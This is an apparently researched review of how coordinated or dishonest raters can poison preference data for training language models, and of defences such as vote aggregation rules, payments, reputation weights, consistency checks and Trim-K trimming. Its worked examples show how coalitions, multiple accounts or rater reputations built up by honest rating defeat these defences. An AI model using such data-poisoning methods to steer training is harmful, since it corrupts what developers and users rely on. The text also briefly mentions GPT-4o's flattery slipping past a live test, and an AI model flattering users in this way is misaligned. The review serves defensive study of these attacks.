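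The first part shrinks only if the median weight approaches the mean, which doesn't happen when preferences are lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters mildly dislike a feature, with a weight of −0.1, and 40% strongly like it, with a weight of 1. The mean weight is 0.34 and the median is −0.1, however many raters there are. The method would minimize the feature, even though maximizing it would give the highest average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that the policy approaches the best one as raters and data increase, but this requires more evenly balanced preferences.

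The method would be hard to use with ordinary chatbot users. The developer would need many comparisons from each person and would have to know which ratings came from the same person, though not that person's name. The guarantee also assumes that the developer chooses the comparisons in advance. Chatbot users choose their own prompts, so a dishonest user could avoid the comparisons that reveal most about their preferences.

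### Coalitions can trade votes

Kleine Buening and colleagues' guarantee limits what one rater can gain while everyone else's data stays the same, but not what several raters can gain by changing their answers together. Moulin's result for groups holds for one feature but doesn't extend to several.

Suppose three raters care about three features, which the developer can set to +1 or −1. Each rater gives a weight of 3 to their own favourite feature and −2 to each of the others. Two of the three raters oppose each feature, so the median rule sets them all to −1, and each rater gets a reward of −3 + 2 + 2 = 1. If two raters agree to lie and report support for each other's favourite, both features change to +1, and those raters each get 3 − 2 + 2 = 3. The third gets −7, and the total reward falls from 3 to −1. If only one of the two had lied, that rater's own reward would have fallen to −3.

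A coalition that wants to change only one feature can outvote the honest raters without a trade, as in the paragraph example. One person with many accounts could do the same, because the method counts each account as a separate rater.

### Paying raters to be truthful

A company can also get around the impossibility theorem by charging raters for their influence. The best-known scheme is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies to learning from preferences. In its basic form, participants report how much each outcome is worth to them, the system chooses the outcome with the highest total value, and each participant pays an amount equal to the loss their report causes the others.

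Suppose one rater values answer A at $5, and two others value answer B at $2 each. A wins by $5 to $4, and its supporter pays $4, the total value the other two lose. If one of B's supporters falsely reports $4, B wins by $6 to $5. But that rater then pays $3, because A would have won by $3 without their report, and B is worth only $2 to them.

The scheme fails if B's two supporters lie together. If each reports $10, B wins by $20 to $5. B would still win if either report were removed, so neither supporter changes the result alone and neither pays anything. One person with two accounts could do the same.

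Other payment schemes reward raters based on how their answers compare with other people's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum, which can encourage honest answers when nobody can check them against a known truth. In the simplest version, a rater earns money for agreeing with another rater, which also rewards a coalition whose members agree on their answers in advance. These schemes also have to pay a rater more than they would gain by lying, so a few cents won't deter someone who profits when a chatbot recommends their product.

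*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) aims more modestly to monitor and pay annotators so that they make an effort. It attributes poor annotations to causes such as exhaustion and lack of expertise, and doesn't assume bad intentions. Even effort is hard to measure, because annotators can legitimately disagree and the trained model's performance reveals little about any one annotator's work.

Researchers have also trained neural networks to design payment rules, mostly for auctions. During training, the network is penalized for any profitable lies that a search finds. An and Du warn that the search can miss the most profitable lies, so a rule that seems to discourage lying in training may fail against someone who searches harder.

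Payments suit contracted annotators better than anonymous users, who would need billing accounts and, under VCG, might have to pay to rate an answer. The usual checks on annotators don't work for anonymous users, so Cai and Li propose showing each user answers from two models, one known to be better, and judging the user's ratings by whether they prefer the better model's answers. This can reveal carelessness, but a strategic user could choose the better answer on ordinary questions and lie only about the topic they want to influence.

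### Giving accurate raters more weight

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use influence as the reward for honesty. In each round, raters report how likely it is that one answer is better than another, and the system averages their reports using a weight for each rater. Later, it learns which answer customers actually preferred and updates the weights:

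new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The step size α controls how quickly inaccurate raters lose weight.

Squared error encourages honesty because a rater expects the smallest error when they report what they believe. If a rater thinks there is a 70% chance that answer A is better, reporting 70% gives an expected squared error of 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30.

Hao and Duan compared the system's total error with that of the single most accurate rater. The gap, called regret, grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average gap per round approaches zero. With equal weights or a median, the total gap can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. However, the guarantee takes a long time to become useful, because with 100 raters and weekly rounds it still allows an average gap of about 0.63 after a year, on a scale where the largest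 possible error is 1. In simulations with invented preferences, their method produced a much smaller gap than equal weights or a median did.

The method assumes that raters want as much weight as possible and don't care what the model does. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real raters are more likely to care about the final policy. Someone who wants to promote a brand could build up weight with honest reports and then lose only a little of it by lying. With 100 raters, 100 rounds and 50 prompts per round, α is about 0.2 under Hao and Duan's formula. A completely false report on one prompt would then reduce a rater's weight by at most 0.4%.

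How well the median discourages misreporting depends on what raters want, as Hao and Duan's changing view of it shows. In 2024, they assumed that raters want the system to choose their own report, and concluded that raters would all report the same number whether or not they believed it. In their follow-up, they acknowledge that the median resists lying by groups when each rater wants the result to be close to an ideal value, but criticize it for not giving full weight to the most accurate rater.

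That follow-up, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), also narrows the method to questions whose answers can be checked later, such as whether a road was congested. It notes that such checks aren't available for ordinary crowdwork. If the checks are wrong with probability at most ε, a rater's best report differs from their true belief by at most ε. The method outperformed five alternatives in tests where GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was trained to judge whether radio channels were busy.

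Reliable outside checks give this method some protection against coalitions, because members can't raise one another's weights by agreeing. Hao and Duan showed that raters can gain by siding with the majority under common methods that estimate accuracy from agreement, but they didn't analyse coalitions. Members who had each earned a high weight could still lie together on one topic. If the checks came from customers' ratings, a coalition could corrupt the checks too. Anonymous users could take part only if the company could recognize them from one round to the next, and new accounts would have to start with little weight.

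### Letting each rater decide a share of the answers

A random dictatorship can perform terribly in the worst case, but it may do much better with real preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies models that repeatedly choose between two options, again assuming that each person's reward is a weighted sum of features. It proves that a method is strategyproof if it settles each question by a separate vote in which extra support for an option never reduces that option's chances. One such method picks a random rater for each question and follows their choice.

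This doesn't contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues' limit, because a method can be strategyproof and still produce poor results. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a random dictatorship can yield an arbitrarily small fraction of the highest possible total reward. This happens when a few people feel very strongly about something and nearly everyone else weakly prefers the opposite.

They found no such pattern in four datasets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers, the last with 2,387 annotators. In all four, the random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible total. These calculations used preferences estimated from people's recorded choices, so they measure how much the method loses when people are honest and don't test how people would behave if they wanted to manipulate it.

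Wojtowicz and colleagues also proved that ordinary pooled training becomes strategyproof under certain conditions. In the Borda count example, four raters who preferred A to B helped A win by falsely ranking C above B, but that example assumed the model would always give the top-ranked answer. If the model instead chooses between pairs of answers, the lie also makes it choose C over B more often, which the liars dislike, and over all the pairs they lose more than they gain.

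The proof holds only under demanding conditions. The model must face the same mix of questions in use as in training, and each rater must always make the same choice between the same two answers. A rater whose honest choice would be A only 70% of the time can gain by choosing it every time. The model must also give each answer about as often as the votes support it. When β is small, the model gives an answer with a narrow majority almost every time, as in the earlier voting examples, and the proof no longer applies.

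Pooled training doesn't require the raters' identities, so in principle this result could apply to anonymous users. But the company must set each person's weight before collecting any reports, and chatbot users can increase their own weight by rating more answers or opening more accounts. A coalition with 10% of the votes on every question would decide about 10% of the answers, and its members could still gain by trading votes.

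*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that limits what a group of raters can achieve instead of trying to remove each rater's incentive to lie. The method finds each answer's lowest vote share against any other answer, then sets the probability of giving each answer in proportion to that share. If 70% of raters prefer one of two answers, the model gives that answer 70% of the time.

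Kim and colleagues' method avoids the magnifying effect of a small β. In the earlier example, a coalition with 10% of the votes cut the policy's probability of giving the majority's answer from 88% to 45%. Under their method, that probability would fall only from 55% to 49.5%. But the model gives the less popular answer almost half the time even without an attack, so the method is unsuitable for questions with a correct answer.

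Lying can still help raters when there are more than two answers. Kim and colleagues proved that if a share w of raters has the same favourite answer, the group cannot raise that answer's probability above (w + 1)/2 by lying. This limit is weak for small groups, since it allows a 20% group to raise its favourite to 60%. The limit is often tighter in practice. For example, if the 20% group's favourite gets 30% of the votes against its strongest rival, lying can raise its probability to no more than about 27%.

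Kim and colleagues tested their method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. When a group lied, the probability that its favourite would be recommended rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under standard RLHF and 1.2 points under a method based on game theory. It rose by about 0.09 points under a version of their own method that leans somewhat towards popular answers. People preferred the recommendations from the version with the proven limit to randomly chosen films 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. They also trained a language model with 3 billion parameters, but measured how well it reflected different groups, not how well it resisted lying.

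The method works from pooled comparisons, so it could include anonymous users without tracking them. But its limit depends on a group's share of the votes, and a person with 500 accounts can have a much larger share than a person with one.

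## Do weighting, cross-checking and filtering stop coordinated raters?

Removing the incentive to lie doesn't stop a coalition that honestly wants an extreme result, or one person with hundreds of accounts. A developer can also try to reduce their influence by weighting raters according to their record, checking their ratings against other evidence, or leaving suspicious ratings out of training. Each approach needs a standard for telling good ratings from bad. Coordinated raters can often meet that standard while lying about the one thing they care about, and sometimes they can change the standard.

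### Weighting raters by their record

Many reliability weights descend from a method that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It estimates the right answers and the raters' accuracy together, without an answer key. In a simple version, the steps are:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as a first guess.
2. Treat each rater's rate of agreement with those guesses as that rater's accuracy.
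3. Work out the answers again, giving more accurate raters more weight.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the answers stop changing.

The full method estimates a separate rate for each kind of mistake. For a choice between two answers, it is usually enough to estimate each rater's overall accuracy, a, and the best weight for that rater's vote is ln(a/(1 − a)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, and one who guesses at random gets zero. One 90% rater can therefore outvote five 60% raters.

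These weights assume that raters make mistakes independently, which coordinated raters don't. Suppose the same ten raters compare answers to many prompts. Six are honest and independently pick the better answer two times in three, while the other four coordinate and always pick the worse one. If ties are broken at random, the majority is wrong on about 78% of the prompts. Judged against the majority, the coordinated raters therefore look 78% accurate and the honest raters only 51%. In the next round, each coordinated rater has a weight of about 1.3 and each honest rater less than 0.04, so the coordinated raters decide every comparison. Under simple majority voting, the honest raters would still have won about 22% of them.

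A coalition too small to do this can build up weight by being honest most of the time. Suppose its members rate 95 prompts carefully and get 90% of them right, then lie on five others. Even if the company knew every right answer, it would measure their accuracy at about 86% and give them a weight of 1.8, compared with 0.7 for an ordinary rater who is right two times in three. On the five prompts where they lie, each member's rating would count more than two and a half times as much as an ordinary rater's.

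The method also needs several people to judge the same item. Cai and Li point out that chatbot comparisons often lack these repeated labels because each user sees answers to their own prompt. Reliability weights are therefore easier to use with paid annotators, or in a system like Community Notes, where many people rate the same note.

### Quality weights for Community Notes

Once X's algorithm for Community Notes has accounted for viewpoint and leniency, it gives every rater the same influence on a note's helpfulness score. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose changing this by adding one number per rater, ρ, to X's formula:

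rating = μ + i(rater) + ρ(rater) × i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

The new number, ρ, measures how strongly a person's ratings rise with a note's helpfulness, after the model accounts for the other terms. Someone who rates at random or purely by politics should get a low ρ. The default ρ is 1 for everyone, which matches X's equal weighting, until the ratings provide evidence for a different value.

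Goyal and colleagues found that giving extra weight to raters whose behaviour the model predicts well would favour extreme partisans, because viewpoint explains almost everything those raters do. By contrast, ρ had only a slight negative correlation with how extreme a rater's viewpoint was.

The researchers fitted the model to 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Most weights stayed close to 1, with 1% of raters below 0.48 and 1% above 1.45. To see whether these differences were real, they split each person's ratings in half at random and calculated a simpler version of ρ from each half. The two values correlated at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50, so a new rater's weight would be unreliable.

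On notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, the new model needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the old one to reach the same accuracy. Accuracy here means closeness to the model's own later score, so a model that quickly settled on a wrong score would also do well on this measure. In simulated data with known helpfulness, where 30% of raters were bad, the new model's error was 26% lower.

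Goyal and colleagues tested two kinds of attack. In the first, they replaced the ratings of up to 100,000 active raters with partisan, random or always favourable ones. The attackers' average ρ was 0.48 to 0.62, compared with 1.0 to 1.12 for honest raters. The attackers did not try to coordinate, so this mainly shows that the model can detect crude or careless rating.

The second test did involve coordination. The researchers formed 100 groups of real raters who leaned the same way politically, and kept their actual rating histories. Each group then gave the lowest rating to a set of well-regarded notes from the other side. The set had as many notes as the group had raters.

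| Raters in each group | Typical shift with equal weights | Typical shift with quality weights | Reduction in squared shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 29% |
| 40 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 39% |
| 80 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 31% |

(Typical shifts are square roots of the average squared shifts, in standard deviations of the note scores.)

Goyal and colleagues report figures for the squared shift, which make the protection look stronger. The typical shift fell by only 4–22%. The smallest groups lost the least influence, probably because ten false ratings have little effect on a record of at least 50 real ones. A coalition that rarely lies can therefore keep most of its weight.

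Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could rate honestly to build a reputation and then use it on a few targets. They also warn that a coordinated group can shift the helpfulness scores the model uses to assess everyone, much as simulated attackers defeated the existing Community Notes filter. They discuss the option of starting new raters with a ρ of zero, so that people have to earn influence. This should make manipulation harder, but the model would need more ratings to score a new note.

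### Capping each account's influence

A company can cap the number of ratings that count from each account without having to decide who is reliable. In the earlier example, a tenth of users each left ten times as many ratings as an ordinary user and together supplied 53% of the total. If the company counted no more than twice the ordinary number from any account, their share would fall to 18%.

A coalition can get around a cap on ratings per account by using more accounts. To supply 100,000 ratings, it would need 500 accounts if the cap were 200 and 5,000 if it were 20. A separate cap for each topic would help against a coalition that concentrates its votes. If each account could contribute only two ratings on a topic, an attacker who wanted 200 ratings on that topic would need 100 accounts, instead of the one that would be enough under an overall cap of 200. The protection from either cap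 depends on how hard it is to get more accounts.

### Checking raters against one another

Comparing raters with their peers is easy because it doesn't require a known right answer. Suppose four coordinated raters always choose B, while six honest raters independently choose A two times in three. A coordinated rater agrees with the other three every time and with each honest rater one time in three, which averages five of the other nine raters (56%). An honest rater agrees with each of the other five honest raters with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 5/9, and with each coordinated rater one time in three, which averages about 4.1 of the other nine (46%). A filter that removed the raters with the lowest agreement would therefore tend to remove honest ones.

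In a large group, coordinated raters score higher on agreement than honest raters once they have enough votes to win the question, which here means 25%. On any one question, agreement scores therefore favour honest raters only while those raters are winning anyway. The scores can help with a question that coordinated raters have won only if those raters also lied on other questions where honest raters still had the majority.

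In *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of failure in a system where many people test the same AI model and report its score. The system discards scores far from the median and combines the rest. The researchers took 100 real scores for one model on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and replaced 10–50% of them with the same inflated score.

With 10% false reports, the combined score rose from 71.90 to 72.70, enough to overtake a rival model's 72.46. The models were already very close, so this resembles a coalition overturning a narrow honest majority. With 50% false reports, the filter kept all 50 false reports and only ten of the 50 honest ones, raising the false share to 83%. Many honest scores probably looked like outliers because they varied naturally, while the false reports were identical. The stated margin of error also shrank as the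 combined score moved further from the original.

The system's other protections don't solve this problem. Participants must commit to a score before they see anyone else's, which stops them from copying but not from agreeing on scores in advance. They also earn more when their score is close to the median, so a coalition that moved the median could collect most of the reward. Participants gave numerical scores rather than preferences between answers, so the exact percentages don't carry over to chatbot ratings.

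### Checking raters against trusted judgments

A coalition can't shift a standard that its members have no part in setting, such as a test question with a known answer. For ordinary users, the closest substitute is Cai and Li's test of whether a user prefers a stronger model's answers to a weaker one's. How well it works depends on μ, the share of comparisons in which a careful person would prefer the stronger model. For Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 0.5 billion parameters, μ is about 0.98, so over 50 comparisons a careful user should pick the larger model's answer about 49 times and a careless one about 25 times. With a more closely matched pair (μ = 0.74), the careful user's total falls to about 37, and chance makes careful and careless users harder to tell apart.

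Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each, kept the 80% who seemed most attentive, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO. In the four main tests, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the starting model by one to six percentage points. Filtering made no difference when both answers came from the same model (μ = 0.5). A large quality gap between the models makes careless users easier to spot, but it also means showing people more bad answers, and they cite evidence that pairs with too large a gap can make DPO less effective.

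The simulations included careless users but no dishonest ones. A coalition member could judge 45 comparisons carefully and use the other five to promote a brand. If the answers praising the brand came from each model about equally often, this person would still pick the stronger model about 47 times out of 50. The method would estimate their attentiveness at 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, above the average of 0.75 in one of Cai and Li's simulated populations. A filter based on this estimate would keep the coalition member while discarding some honest but careless users.

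A company could instead check a topic directly by asking a trusted panel to compare answers about it. Suppose 60% of honest people prefer answer A, but a coalition has reduced A's share of the user ratings to 45%. With 100 independent judgments, the panel's estimate would have a standard error of about five points, so a 15-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance. This check can reveal a coalition whose members have perfect records on every other topic. But covering 1,000 topics this way takes 100,000 judgments, and the company has to guess which topics an attacker might choose. It also has to pick panel members fairly, or the panel could introduce its own bias.

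### Checking raters against their own earlier answers

A company can show someone the same comparison twice to see whether their choice changes. This can catch a person who clicks at random, but coordinated raters pass the check easily. In the ten-rater example, a coalition member who always chooses B passes every time. An honest rater who judges afresh each time, choosing A two times in three, repeats their earlier choice only 56% of the time.

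Sincere people are also less consistent than a strict test would require. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where someone had rated very similar material twice, and counted a difference of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. They found that 20% of the repeated ratings were inconsistent in PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, and 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset of judgments about harmful prompts.

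One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harmfulness under one wording and 0 under another. The inconsistency wasn't limited to a few bad annotators, and personal characteristics barely predicted it. Removing inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms.

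Ghafouri and colleagues note that consistency checks can't detect raters who interpret a criterion such as helpfulness differently but apply their interpretation consistently. The checks would also miss a rater who consistently follows a coalition's instructions. Repeating questions is therefore a reasonable way to measure ordinary annotation quality, but a poor way to detect organised attacks.

### Losses for random mistakes

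A developer can also leave the raters alone and change how the model learns from their labels. One established correction for DPO assumes that a known share ε of labels got flipped at random, and replaces the usual loss with

[(1 − ε) × loss(label as given) − ε × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this corrected loss equals the loss on the clean labels. In voting terms, the correction subtracts the flip rate ε from an answer's observed share and divides the result by 1 − 2ε. If 70% of honest labels favour A and 30% of all labels are flipped at random, A's observed share is 58%. Subtracting 0.3 from 0.58 and dividing by 0.4 gives the original 70%.

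The same correction increases the damage from a deliberate attack. Suppose 75% of honest labels favour A, and an attacker flips 30% of all the labels from A to B. A's share falls to 45%, and the correction reduces it to 37.5%. The correction exaggerates the lead of whichever side is ahead, even if an attacker put it ahead, because it is based on the assumption that honest raters disagreed less than the recorded labels indicate.

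*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* reports the same pattern in an experiment with log-linear policies on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences. After 30% of the labels were flipped at random, the corrected policy was closer than the ordinary DPO policy to one trained on clean labels (a distance of 0.010 compared with 0.041). After a targeted attack on the same share of labels, the corrected policy was farther from it than the ordinary one (1.079 compared with 0.289). These distances are KL divergences over 100 possible answers to each prompt, where zero means the two policies match.

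### Removing the most influential pairs

In the same work, Yang, Xu and Lai, who had earlier designed the targeted attack, propose a defence called Trim-K. In a log-linear policy, flipping a pair's label causes a fixed shift in the gradient. The size of that shift, called the pair's influence, is the same whichever answer the label favours, so a developer can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the most influence, where K is the largest number of flips the developer expects. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but gives them less weight, and the most influential pairs get the least.

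Yang, Xu and Lai split the resulting error into two parts. Clean bias is the error the defence introduces even when no feedback is poisoned, in this case by removing honest pairs. The surviving attack is the effect of the false labels still in the data. They proved limits on both parts for any attack that flips at most K labels.

Consider 1,000 pairs, of which 50 have an influence of 2 and the rest 0.5. With no defence, 50 flips could shift the average gradient by up to 0.1. Trimming the 50 influential pairs limits the remaining attack to about 0.026, but the clean bias could be as high as 0.125, so the combined limit is higher than with no defence. This is true of every dataset when the limits are calculated from influence scores alone. Trimming can still help, because the actual clean bias may be much smaller than its limit, but measuring it exactly requires clean labels, which the developer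 doesn't have. The proof doesn't show that trimming is better than ordinary DPO, so the case for it depends on experiments.

In the main experiment, the attacker again flipped 30% of the labels, and the defender knew this figure. Some versions also penalized moving the policy's weights away from the reference policy's.

| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Flips of the most influential pairs | Targeted attack |
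|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO corrected for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with the penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with the penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with the penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

(Figures are distances from a policy trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels, so lower is better.)

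Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it removes, and the remaining distance of 0.018 was all clean bias. But it did worse than ordinary DPO against the targeted attack. It removed only 42% of the false labels, and the other pairs it removed were honest. This cut the share of false labels from 30% to about 25%, but the policy still moved further from the clean one because the discarded honest pairs were also influential.

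Against the targeted attack, the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding Trim-K reduced it only slightly further, to 0.118. But when there is no attack, the penalty keeps the policy from learning everything in the honest labels.

### Smaller attacks and a wrong guess

Yang, Xu and Lai also ran the targeted attack on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets: Stanford Human Preferences, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and UltraFeedback.

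| Dataset | Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Trim-K | DPO with the penalty | Trim-K with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Stanford | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| Anthropic | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Anthropic | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

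(These distances cover only the two answers in each pair, so they aren't comparable with those in the previous table.)

The penalty cut the distance by at least 40% on all three datasets when 30% of the labels were flipped, but roughly doubled it or worse when 5% were flipped. Most of the successful attacks on language models in earlier experiments poisoned 5% of the data or less, and at that level these defences did more harm than the attack. The comparison isn't exact, because the distance is an average over ordinary prompts and would hardly show whether a defence had removed a backdoor or a change in the answers on one narrow topic.

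A real developer also has to guess K. If K is lower than the true number of flips, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is higher, the method discards more honest data than necessary. In the 160,000-pair experiment, setting K to 30% when there was no attack gave a distance of 0.018 with Trim-K and 0.007 with Soft-Trim-K.

The researchers also fixed a targeted attack at 20% of the labels and varied the defender's guess of that share from zero to 32%. Without the penalty, higher guesses generally made Trim-K worse. On the Anthropic data, its distance rose from 0.082 with no trimming to 0.110 with the highest guess. With the penalty, the guess hardly mattered, and the distance stayed between 0.063 and 0.064. When the researchers chose K by comparing the results with the clean policy, which a real developer wouldn't have, they picked a value at or above the true 20% in only 15 of 36 cases.

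The guarantees don't extend to full language models, where the influence of each label changes during training. In a preliminary test on a very small neural network, Trim-K with the penalty again beat the penalty alone against a 30% attack, and Trim-K without the penalty again did worse than ordinary DPO. Recalculating the influence scores during training helped slightly.

### Attackers who watch and adapt

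Trim-K assumes that the attacker flips labels once, before training starts. If a company updates its model continually, attackers can see how the model responds and change their ratings. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to prove limits on what such an attacker can achieve.

They consider a system that updates its parameters θ after each new piece of data. With a fixed probability ε, that data comes from an attacker who knows everything that has happened so far. The attacker can choose any value within a permitted range and wants to make some measure of harm as large as possible on average over time. For any function λ of the parameters, the long-run average harm can't exceed the largest possible value of

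current harm + expected λ after the update − current λ

over all parameters and all permitted attacks. This works because λ acts as a running balance. When the steps are added together, each step's closing balance cancels the next step's opening balance, and only the harm contributes to the long-run average. The limit holds however cleverly the attacker adapts, but a badly chosen λ gives a limit too high to be useful.

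Bose and colleagues illustrate the setup with a system that estimates an average. Suppose the honest data average 1, the attacker can submit any value up to 10, and 5% of the data come from the attacker, who wants the estimate to be as high as possible. If the harm is simply the estimate itself, a suitable λ gives a limit of

(0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10) / (1 + σ)

where σ is the strength of a penalty that pulls the estimate towards zero. With no penalty, the attacker can raise the long-run average from 1 to 1.45 and no further. With σ at 0.5, the attack can add only 0.30 instead of 0.45, but the estimate would be 0.67 even without an attack. This is the same choice between clean bias and surviving attack as before. Bose and colleagues suggest choosing settings that minimize the ordinary error plus a multiple of the certified limit, averaged over the kinds of data the system might encounter.

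This work derives usable limits only for estimating averages and for simple linear classifiers. It leaves other systems to future research, so it gives no comparable guarantee for a chatbot. The fixed probability ε is also hard to apply to ratings, because a coalition that casts 1% of all votes may cast half of the votes on one topic.

### Accounts, staged release and rollback

Some protections don't require judging individual ratings. Account verification makes it more expensive for one person to run many accounts, which is what makes a cap effective. Yang, Xiang and colleagues' evaluation system charges a deposit for the same reason. Neither measure stops a coalition of real people. If a cap meant that an attack needed 5,000 accounts, about 3% of the subscribers to a Telegram channel as large as the one that targeted a Community Note could supply them.

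Waiting before using new ratings would give a company time to look for sudden bursts on one topic before they affect a model. A staged release, which gives a small share of users the new version first, limits how many people a bad update reaches. Its value depends on what the company measures during the trial. OpenAI's live comparison didn't catch GPT-4o's flattery. A coalition could also give the new version good ratings, and a backdoor would probably go unnoticed either way. Independent tests on topics that people have a motive to manipulate would be more informative.

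Rollback limits how long the damage lasts. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o. In that time, a company on Cursor's five-hour schedule would have produced four or five more versions. Such a company therefore has to keep older models and a record of which ratings went into each one. It also has to remove the false ratings, or the next round of training could bring the problem back. If a campaign has been running slowly for months, the company may have no recent version from before it began.

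### Which combination to use

No experiment has tested these measures together on a chatbot in use, so any recommendation must be partly inferred from the weaknesses of each. The strongest case is for combining per-topic caps on verified accounts with trusted judgments on selected topics. The caps force a coalition to recruit more people or buy more accounts, and the trusted judgments provide a standard that those accounts can't shift. Staged release and rollback are worth adding because they also help when raters are honest, as with GPT-4o.

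Reputation weights are useful against careless and crude raters, as long as the company doesn't treat a good record as proof of honesty on every topic. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy can limit a very large attack, but it lowers accuracy even when there is no attack. The evidence doesn't support using Trim-K alone, or relying on a correction for random mistakes when there is a serious risk of deliberate ones.

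The hardest attacker to stop would be a small, patient group that rates honestly on everything except one obscure question. Caps would hardly affect it, and its members would have excellent records. A company's best chance of finding such a group is to use its trusted judgments where ratings are few and somebody stands to gain, such as on recommendations in a small but profitable market.

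## What do these defences cost people with minority preferences?

Suppose 20 of 100 raters give identical labels and disagree with the other 80. Ten of them hold a minority preference, meaning a sincere preference shared by a small part of the people the model serves. The other ten belong to a coalition. A rule that uses only the labels can count all 20, ignore them all or give them all less weight, but it can't separate the sincere raters from the coalition any better than chance.

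If a coalition and a sincere minority give identical ratings, no algorithm can tell them apart from the ratings alone. Real groups rarely match exactly, but a coalition can come close by copying people who sincerely hold the view.

The harm from discarding clusters of dissenting raters depends on how many are sincere groups and how many are coalitions trying to steer the system. If a company finds 100 clusters and five are coalitions, discarding them all excludes 95 sincere groups to stop five attacks. If 60 are coalitions, discarding them all is easier to defend, though it still excludes 40 sincere groups. A company usually doesn't know how many of the clusters are coalitions.

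### What could tell the groups apart?

The company needs information beyond the labels. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, suggest looking at how long people spend on each task, how often clients accepted their earlier work, and how they answer test questions. A burst of similar ratings may also mean that somebody organized them. But sincere people also react in bursts, for instance after a news story, and careful raters sometimes fail test questions. Using account history puts newcomers at a disadvantage and requires the company to keep identifiers it might otherwise remove for privacy.

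Stated reasons can show that a dissenting rater knows something the others missed. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, cites research in conflict zones where annotators disagreed on as much as 71% of hate speech. Munir, Mah and colleagues argue that only discussion among local experts can resolve such disagreement. However, requiring written reasons takes up raters' time and favours people who write easily. A coalition could also use a language model to write a different plausible reason for each of its accounts.

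Verifying raters' identities helps against fake accounts but not against a coalition of real people, and it excludes anyone who lacks documents or needs to stay anonymous. Munir and colleagues describe women in South Asia who may annotate in secret, on cheap devices, because of restrictions at home. An identity check could expose them, and a check on working time could flag their interruptions as carelessness. The review also warns that intrusive monitoring, such as using cameras to detect workers' emotions, pushes people to give the answers they think the client wants.

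Privacy protection can make the problem harder. In federated learning, people's devices train on their own data and send only model updates to a central server. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites work showing that standard defences can filter out honest participants with statistically rare data, particularly members of minorities. Some systems also add random noise to the updates to prevent anyone from reconstructing the data behind them. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns that this noise can make honest updates about rare cases look more like malicious ones. That paper studied rare types of network attack rather than groups of people, but a defence that looks for unusual updates would have the same difficulty with either.

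### Who bears the loss?

Suppose raters place their ideal answer on a scale from 0 (blunt) to 1 (gentle). If 70% want 0 and 30% want 1, the mean is 0.3 and the median is 0. The 30% have no influence on the median, which would still be 0 if they all asked for 0.5.

The median is a defensible choice here because the average distance between the result and people's ideals is 0.30, compared with 0.42 for the mean. But with the median, the 30% minority bears the entire loss, and each of them ends up a full point from what they want. With the mean, they are 0.7 away and the majority is 0.3 away.

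The median gives the same result whether the 30% are a coalition or sincere raters. It stops a coalition from moving the result by 0.3, but if the raters are sincere, that 0.3 difference is entirely bias.

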